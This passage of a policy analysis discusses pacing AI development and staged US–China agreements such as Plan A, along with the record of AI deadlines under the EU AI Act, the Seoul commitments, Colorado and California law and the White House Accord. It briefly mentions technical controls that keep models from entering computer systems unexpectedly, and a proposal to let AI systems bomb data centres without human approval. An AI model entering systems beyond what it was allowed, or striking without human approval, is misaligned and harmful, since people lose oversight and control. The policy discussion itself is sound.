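Monitoring chips means monitoring what people do with them. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement might expose secrets and would create some openings for authoritarian government, though they think the risk of authoritarianism is greater on the present course. Their research ban would probably be the most intrusive part, since officials would question scientists about their ideas. Alexander argues for moving forward on the related ground that stopping all progress in algorithms could require measures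 that look authoritarian.

Plan A separates the two kinds of data centre to limit the intrusion. Most chatbot conversations and business uses would stay private, and companies would not have to keep any record of them if the model were somewhat behind the frontier. Work in dangerous fields, such as research related to engineered pandemics, would be logged. This distinction is reasonable, but someone has to keep deciding which fields are dangerous, and officials could find it easy to add more fields once the equipment is in place.

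### Smaller first steps

Many of these problems shrink if governments commit to less at first. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact in which the two countries agree on warning signs and on brakes that each can enforce without trusting the other. The warning signs should be easier to negotiate than a ceiling that binds from the first day, because governments could write them down before anyone knows which country will trigger them first.

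Plan A describes a scenario in which the international deal comes before serious national regulation. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote it, now think it may be better to start at home and expand later. They argue that this would also slow China down, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less capable ones to copy. Chinese companies would still narrow the gap if they did enough of their own research.

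Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so supporters and opponents argue about different policies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published the same day, gives one of the more concrete answers. Each company would regularly disclose how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The government would then cap the share used to make models more capable.

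Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for this purpose. Under a 15% cap, it would have to move 49 percentage points to other uses, such as serving customers or safety research. The company would slow down somewhat but could earn money from most of the freed chips, so the cap would cost it much less than switching them off. Auditors would have to decide which experiments count toward the cap, including those that improve both safety and capability. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to put in place a more lasting agreement, such as Plan A or MIRI's halt.

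## Have deadlines for AI held so far?

Legislators and companies have set deadlines for some AI obligations, but none of these obligations limits how capable a model may become. The first deadline was in February 2025, so the record covers less than two years. Almost all of it consists of domestic laws and voluntary promises. Deadlines for publishing documents about frontier models have mostly held, but the European Union and Colorado have both postponed deadlines for changing the AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

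### Europe's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act is the closest example so far of an AI phase-in schedule shared by several states, though the EU's 27 members also share a parliament and a court, which the United States and China do not. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations were due to apply in stages until August 2027. In July 2026 the EU moved some of the dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table draws on that law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date.

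| Original date | Obligation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | bans on practices such as social scoring | applied on time |
| 2 August 2025 | rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models | applied on time, with fines possible only from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | most remaining rules | applied on time, apart from those below |
| 2 August 2026 | machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | moved to 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
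| 2 August 2026 | a supervised test programme for AI in every country | moved to 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | moved to 2 December 2027 |
| 2 August 2027 | high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | moved to 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules, the most demanding part of the Act, require makers to manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and let people oversee the system. In the Omnibus, legislators said they were postponing these rules because technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were all late.

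The missing standards were a practical problem. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, and a standard would describe how to measure it. Authorities also presume that a company following an official standard complies with the law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for explaining which systems count as high-risk. By then, several governments had not named the bodies that would enforce the law, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

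Chayes and Chayes would recognise this as a lack of capacity, but the EU also wanted to reduce the burden on business. HaystackID (2026), a legal technology company, reports that the Omnibus was the seventh package of "simplification" measures the Commission had proposed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that the EU has only given itself more time to deal with them.

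As with the sulphur limit on ship fuel, the original dates would have applied if legislators had done nothing, but this time large majorities wanted a delay. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and member governments gave final approval on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules were due, which the law firm Garrigues described as "the very last minute" in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Companies that had spent money to be ready for August gained little from it, while those that had gambled on a delay were proved right, so companies will probably find the next deadline less believable.

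The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. Parliament and the member governments preferred what EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, calls "a fixed timeline". Late standards therefore no longer postpone the rules automatically, but if the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another extension.

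The later dates also widen a possible loophole. If a maker sells one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline, it may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the rules, until it significantly changes the design. In November 2027, a company could launch a tool for screening job applicants and then sell it to private employers for years. Most AI software changes too often for this to work indefinitely. Still, the rule gives makers a reason to launch early and update slowly, as the ozone treaty gave refrigerant makers a reason to overproduce by setting baseline years in the future.

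The Omnibus also added a ban with a short deadline. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, some transparency duties, including those for deepfakes, were not postponed.

The rules for general-purpose models began on time without any official standards, which the Commission had not requested by October 2026. It relied instead on a code of practice, published in July 2025, over two months late but about three weeks before the rules applied. So missing standards do not fully explain why the high-risk rules were delayed. The general-purpose rules affected far fewer companies, and those companies faced no EU fines for breaking them in the first year. Several already had safety policies that covered part of the code.

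### The promise made in Seoul

Many of those policies followed from an earlier deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out at what level the company would consider a risk intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model that it could not keep below that level.

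In March 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed. The other eight, which included IBM, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, faced no penalty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise led at most nine companies to write their first.

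Elon Musk's xAI, one of the twelve, is the clearest case so far of a company gaming an AI deadline. It published only a draft, on the day the Paris summit opened. The draft covered future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it placed no limits on the models the company was selling. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took six.

The frameworks were also weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, scored all twelve against 65 criteria for managing risk, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. The criteria were stricter than what the companies had promised in Seoul, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. But the assessors also found that almost none of the frameworks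 specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development, which is close to what the Seoul commitments centrally required. Although most of the signatories met the deadline, few gave outsiders a clear way to tell when they would have to stop development.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed its AI law in May 2024. Like the EU's high-risk rules, it covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or rent them a home. Companies would have had to assess the effects of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

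Colorado's legislators tried to amend the law in spring 2025 but could not agree on how, and at a special session that August they only moved the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system plays a part in a decision, explain a refusal and offer a review by a person. It drops the general duty to prevent discrimination. Colorado therefore postponed its original obligation once and then dropped much of it before any company had to comply. Some of the narrowing may be sensible, since small firms had complained that they could not assess software they had bought from others, but opponents also had more than two years to press for a narrower law.

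California's SB 53 took effect as planned on 1 January 2026, three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Three weeks before the law took effect, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the order did not itself suspend any of them.

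The simplest explanation for California meeting its deadline is that SB 53 required less. Most of the companies it covers had already published frameworks, and it applies to a handful of rich developers rather than every firm that uses AI to screen tenants or job applicants. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, which removed the most demanding proposals before anyone set the date. Downs and colleagues would expect compliance with such a shallow commitment.

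SB 53 turned a voluntary promise into one that a court can enforce, but companies still write the frameworks they must follow. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the framework, though unclearly worded, was meant to require those safeguards only for models able to act with more autonomy. A regulator would have to settle what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether it had broken the law.

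### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the White House announced dates it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

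By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. These controls should, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

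None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can yet say whether the companies will meet them. As with the textile quotas, much depends on what counts as meeting a deadline. The first will be easy to meet because it requires companies only to hire an auditor. A company that signs a contract on 31 December will have met it even if the auditor has seen nothing, and Stan points out that no date is set for auditors to finish their work.

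The Accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force that oversees it has warned AI companies that it will not tolerate late incident reports. On 15 October the task force also began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Both of the companies' deadlines fall before then. The possibility of stricter rules gives the companies some reason to comply, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

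### Anthropic slows itself down

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if progress is not good enough by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

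The restart therefore depends on a condition, and Anthropic decides whether it has met that condition. The company announced the delay after it had begun, so outsiders had no earlier deadline to judge it against. Amodei writes that independent evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic. They might be able to confirm such a pause in future.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if its competitors carried on, which resembles the reasoning of the bank regulators who waited for one another over Basel III. Nine months later Anthropic accepted a delay that its rivals had not matched. A company can evidently choose to delay without a binding rule, though without one it can also withdraw a promise without anyone's consent.

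The delay will probably slow AI development as a whole by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay of that length can erase a large part of one company's lead.

Anthropic's other new rule may have a larger effect because it applies to every model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training such a model, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment, and the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for a national law. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of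 models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, as he supposes they might, the waits would total 84 days.

Even that is probably too high, because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. Both figures are as uncertain as the project's own estimates for a national rule.

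In September, after Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The 14-day rule is more predictable than the six-week delay because it covers every new frontier model Anthropic trains. To verify compliance, an evaluator would need access to Anthropic's internal records of which model its researchers used and when.

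## What does the record predict for a staged AI agreement?

An AI agreement could fail because a government leaves it or because governments take its steps late. When the older weapons treaties ended, the missiles that each side had destroyed under inspection stayed destroyed. An agreement that held AI below a ceiling and then collapsed would leave the chips and the knowledge in place, so how long it lasts matters more than it did for those treaties.

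### How long would it last?

The AI Futures Project does not expect the agreement in Plan A, its scenario of a rising ceiling shared by the United States and China, to be very stable. According to Friedman, the project's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of Plan A's writers, gives a co-author's estimate as about 50% and puts the separate risk that a secret project overtakes the deal at around 20%.

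If the 48% risk were spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 6.3% a year (0.937^10 ≈ 0.52). The deal would then have an 82% chance of surviving three years and a 72% chance of surviving five.

A risk of this size also affects what governments do while the deal lasts, so doubts about whether an agreement will survive can help to end it. In the first section's example, a patient government valued future cooperation at 45 and so accepted a step that would lose it 30. If it also expects a 6.3% chance each year that the agreement will end regardless of what the government does, it values that cooperation at only about 27 and refuses the step.

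The risk that a deal breaks is unlikely to be the same every year. President Trump left the Iran deal less than sixteen months after taking office, so a new president may matter more than the passing of another year. Suppose a deal starts in 2029 and can break only when a new presidential term begins, in 2033 and 2037, with a 28% risk each time. The first three years are then safe. Suppose instead that the risk is highest at the start, because nobody has tested the monitoring equipment, and that it is 15% in each of the first two years and lower after that. The deal then has only a 69% chance of surviving three years. Both patterns give the same 48% chance that the deal breaks within ten years.

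The ten-year figure is uncertain. Of the five weapons agreements discussed earlier, only the Iran deal ended within ten years of taking effect, a failure rate of 20%. New START lost its inspections after nine years, and counting that as serious impairment raises the rate to 40%. A stricter count could include the chemical weapons treaty, because the two countries with the largest stockpiles missed the original ten-year deadline, which would raise it to 60%. Even if only the Iran deal counts, one failure in five cases is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project asks for more serious research on how often such deals decline and how Plan A differs from them.

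All these odds assume that governments have made the deal. Friedman reports that individual authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, had raised his estimate from 15% to 18% by August 2026, according to an interview with Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. Multiplying 18%, the highest of these estimates, by the 48% gives about a 9% chance that governments make the deal and then keep it in good order for a decade.

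A long deal is also not necessarily a good one. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives a guess of 95% for the chance of a great future after ten well-run years of Plan A, 50% if governments spend those years enforcing harsh compute caps that make no allowance for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they illustrate why five years of useful safety work may be worth more than ten years of waiting.

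### What a breakdown would leave behind

Under Plan A, companies would keep building data centres while the ceiling held back the models. Tom Davidson objects, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, that this would make a later breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. The deal is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better successors faster and faster. Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If ten times the compute makes the explosion five times as fast, a hundred times the compute makes it 25 times as fast.

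The table shows how long an explosion that would have lasted a year without the extra chips would take under different assumptions.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | If the deal ends in 2033 | If it ends in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Kokotajlo's rough guess) | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times (Davidson's figure) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times (the project's best guess for a tenfold cut, reversed) | 10 days | 7 hours |

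The shortest times are hard to believe. In a comment on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader points out that some steps take time no matter how much computing power is available. If an experiment has to run for a week, more chips cannot produce the result in an hour. Researchers should also know more about controlling AI by then, so an explosion that is 25 times as fast would not necessarily be 25 times as dangerous.

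Besides the problem with chips, Plan A makes new algorithms public even when governments forbid companies to use them, so a cheater could start using all of the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try this, and a government that feared a rival might do so would have a reason to go first. The added danger is large if a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion without a deal, but Davidson accepts that it is small if extinction was almost certain anyway.

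Under the plan, the extra chips would be destroyed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that new data centres would have kill switches that either government could use. A cruder backup is to build each country's data centres near the other country. If the deal collapsed, governments would keep only a reserve of chips, split as they were before the deal, about 80% American and 8% Chinese.

Davidson doubts that governments could detect cheating and destroy the chips within days, and even more that they would choose to. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would also stop each government from destroying the other's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Destruction would also cut China's computing power from roughly half of America's to a tenth. Friedman adds that such exposed and valuable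 sites could tempt a government to strike first or to act on a false alarm. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, which would address the doubt about whether governments would act but make a false alarm far worse.

The older cases give another reason to doubt that this penalty would do much about minor cheating. Mexico's tariffs and the threat to Mauritania's ozone funding worked because they were small enough to use. This penalty would badly damage the economy of the government imposing it, and no government would accept that over a disputed training log.

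Davidson leans towards limiting compute instead. Governments would stop construction of data centres and chip factories, and capabilities would rise slowly through better software. The drawback is that a secret project can copy software much more easily than it can steal a guarded data centre. Extra chips also let developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in text people can read. A reader replying to Forethought argues that software progress is less predictable than chip-building and harder to govern. The AI Futures Project thinks a version of Plan A that limits compute might be easier to enforce and deserves its own scenario.

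Davidson's best argument is that governments can add chips later if the software route looks dangerous, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The Iran deal supports this, because Iran needed years to rebuild what it had given up, while a government under Plan A would have nothing to rebuild.

### What a late step costs

The Basel governors could postpone their rules by a year without banking changing much. If a measure of AI capability doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold during a one-year delay. Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, estimates that better algorithms and more compute together produce a gain of 12 to 15 times a year, close to that pace. By comparison, solar installations, a fast-growing industry by ordinary standards, grew by a factor of 1.5 a year from 2001 to 2010.

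A trend that doubles every three months would grow fortyfold during the EU's sixteen-month postponement of its rules on AI in hiring and credit. It would grow by a factor of about a million over the five years by which governments could have deferred the sulphur limit, which mostly shows that such a trend should not be extrapolated that far.

These measures do not measure how dangerous a model is, so a sixteenfold rise in either does not mean sixteen times the risk. The Centre's figure combines the inputs to AI development, not what a model can do. METR measures performance more directly with a *time horizon*, the time a person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. But its tasks are mostly in software and have clear right answers. The time horizon doesn't show whether a model would deceive its users or help someone build a weapon, and a model that fails half of the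 time may be of little use on its own.

The pace of AI progress also depends partly on the agreement itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used OpenAI's forecasts of its own spending to illustrate how slower growth in compute would delay models' ability to manage month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. It also estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 3.5 each year. If that continued under a fixed compute limit, after three years developers could do with the permitted compute what now takes 43 times as much.

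When countries took a step late in the ozone and weapons treaties, some of the harm remained. Plan A's first step is similar, because AI development continues at full speed until governments take it. But each later step lets companies train more capable models, so governments will be tempted to take it too early. Companies and voters will want the next step before researchers have finished the safety tests, and officials may interpret the results generously, as they did with Italy's debt before the euro.

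### Which causes carry over to AI?

Refrigerator makers could switch from CFCs to other gases, which made the Montreal Protocol's phase-out dates much cheaper to meet. Existing AI models are a partial substitute for more capable ones. Kokotajlo expects enormous economic growth even if progress stops at human level, so businesses might accept a ceiling on capability. Armed forces have less reason to accept one, because no model below the ceiling can replace the advantage of being ahead of a rival.

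AI is closer to the ozone case in having few producers. Governments could control most of the supply of advanced chips through a handful of companies. But DuPont expected to earn money from the replacements for CFCs, whereas a limit on chips would only reduce Nvidia's sales. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls. Nvidia would have a reason to support Plan A because the plan lets the stock of chips grow, so the change that best answers Davidson's objection would also lose the support of a powerful company. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also have power over the chip supply and would want something in return for their help.

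Outside measurement would be better at detecting large data centres than improved algorithms. Air samples exposed the illegal CFC-11 because gas escaped from factories and foam. A large data centre draws a lot of power, but a better algorithm leaves no such trace. The Plan A team's median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. According to Friedman, the team's assessment lists core work on inspection and on honest reporting as late or not started.

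The ozone fund paid China in yearly instalments as auditors confirmed its cuts. Plan A would reward China largely with algorithms, which the United States cannot take back once Chinese researchers have read them. Permission to buy chips would work better as a reward, because the seller can stop the next delivery.

Delay by competitors could damage an AI agreement more than it damaged Basel III. A country that applies a banking rule alone loses some business, but one that slows AI alone may fear for its security. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China is behind in important parts of AI and gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. American officials who believe this will see any Chinese delay as bad faith and delay their own steps in response.

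Whether a staged AI agreement is back-loaded depends on which step governments take first. Plan A would put the most painful step first. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that governments can reverse. That agreement would be easier to sign, but it would postpone the painful limits until companies have more chips and more to lose. The textile industry's campaign for extra time suggests that AI companies would then ask for more time too.

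Of the causes of failure, expiring political support most clearly applies to a staged AI agreement. A ten-year deal that began in 2029 would run into a third presidential term. Congress funded the destruction of chemical weapons for decades, but hardly anyone wanted to keep those weapons, while AI would become more valuable every year. Support might last longer if many voters gained from the deal, as Western retailers gained from the end of the textile quotas.

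On this record, both governments would probably declare their chips on time if they signed at all. Their declarations might be incomplete, which inspectors would find hard to prove. The greater dangers are that governments raise the ceiling before the safety tests justify it, and that a new president ends a deal that is working.

### A four-step schedule, revised

Plan A leaves governments to settle most disputes case by case. The AI Futures Project, replying to a critic, defended this as better than the present situation but invited proposals for a more specific structure. The table shows a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, first as hurried negotiators might draft it and then with changes based on the older cases.

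| | First draft | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | January 2028: each country reports its AI chips | January 2028: inspectors count the chips and seal any above the December 2026 level |
| Step 2 | January 2030: each limits its chips to its average for the ends of 2028 and 2029 | July 2028: data centres restrict the connections between chips, and frontier training stops |
| Step 3 | January 2031: inspectors may visit | Training resumes under a ceiling once an outside panel finds that the monitoring works; its report is due in July 2029 |
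| Step 4 | Frontier training stops when both governments agree that the monitoring works | Every July from 2030: the ceiling rises if models pass the panel's tests and both governments agree |
| Delays | on request | one of 90 days, with a penalty; longer only if the other country agrees |
| End | 2032, unless both renew | none; six months' notice to leave |

The baseline in the first draft has the same fault as the HFC baselines, because it rewards growth in future years. Suppose the United States has 10 million chips at the end of 2027 and doubles the number each year. It has 20 million a year later and 40 million the year after, so its limit is 30 million, three times what it had before the agreement began. Setting the baseline at a date before the talks prevents this. The agreement should also count chips by performance. Otherwise each country could replace old chips with much faster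 ones, much as the textile importers used square metres to avoid lifting quotas on clothing.

A past baseline would also lock in the American lead, which China might refuse to accept. Suppose the limits are 10 million chips for the United States and 2 million for China. China could receive licences for another million a year for three years, each depending on a clean inspection. The two countries' combined stock would grow from 12 million to 15 million. By Davidson's ratio, an intelligence explosion after the agreement broke down would be about 17% faster, compared with 25 times faster under Plan A in 2033. The United States should also license replacements for worn-out chips every year. Otherwise it would have nothing to withhold after the third delivery, which is the problem Lockwood and Thomas describe.

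Inspectors should count chips, which they can already do, before anything else in the agreement depends on the numbers. The eurozone did the reverse with Greece, admitting it nine years before Eurostat could properly examine its accounts. Inspectors cannot yet reliably tell what a running chip is doing, but Kokotajlo says that limiting the connections between chips makes training extremely inefficient while still letting a data centre answer customers' questions. Companies could therefore earn money during the halt, although they would still fight it hard.

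The two restrictive steps begin on fixed dates, so neither government can delay them by questioning the equipment. The later steps depend on tests because relaxing the rules too early could be disastrous. The panel must report by a set date, unlike the European standards bodies that delayed the AI Act. Its members should come from countries that gain nothing from a higher ceiling.

The agreement could also name warning signs that would lower the ceiling. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about AI choose such signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25%, and that sceptics become more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, because AI developers have already crossed many supposed red lines. Making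 the response automatic would help a little, since officials would have to act to stop it rather than to start it.

The agreement on customs procedures lets a developing country delay by eighteen months with almost nothing more than a request. If AI doubles every three months, it would change 64-fold in that time, and it would double in 90 days. A country that takes a 90-day extension would have to put a tenth of its chips under seal until it catches up. Russia accepted a similar condition, limits on its CFC exports, when it needed more time. A country with a real technical problem could accept such a condition, but one that was only stalling would have less reason to ask for an extension.

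Like New START, the first draft would lapse if the two governments could not agree to renew it. Under the revised version, the existing ceiling would stay in place if they could not agree, as the sulphur date did. The danger is that nothing would ever change, as with the IMF's open-ended transition. Each government would at least have to explain a refusal in response to the panel's yearly report. Either government could still leave, but inspections would continue during the six months of notice, giving the other some warning.

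This version would be harder to sign than the first draft, because it requires more in the first year than most treaties require in ten. It also couldn't stop a determined president from breaking the seals.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The older cases are few, and they have the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised, since governments mostly sign agreements they expect to keep. The ozone treaty gets so much attention partly because it succeeded. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker presenting the treaty proposal cites the ozone and weapons treaties as precedents, but warns against concluding that such an agreement would be normal or that anyone fully knows how to make one.

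The National Institute for Public Policy rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories and talent, so inspectors cannot count and cap it like a class of weapons. This is a fair objection to limits on algorithms or skilled people, but it is much weaker against limits on chips, which inspectors can count.

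The stakes have no precedent either. Scientists took about six years to find the extra CFC-11 and trace it to eastern China, and there was still time to stop it. Davidson fears that a government that broke an AI deal in the 2030s could have superintelligence within a week. If that is even roughly right, other governments could not correct a breach after the fact, although they corrected most breaches in the older cases. A danger that large might also make governments more careful than they have been about banks or refrigerants, but no earlier agreement provides evidence of that.
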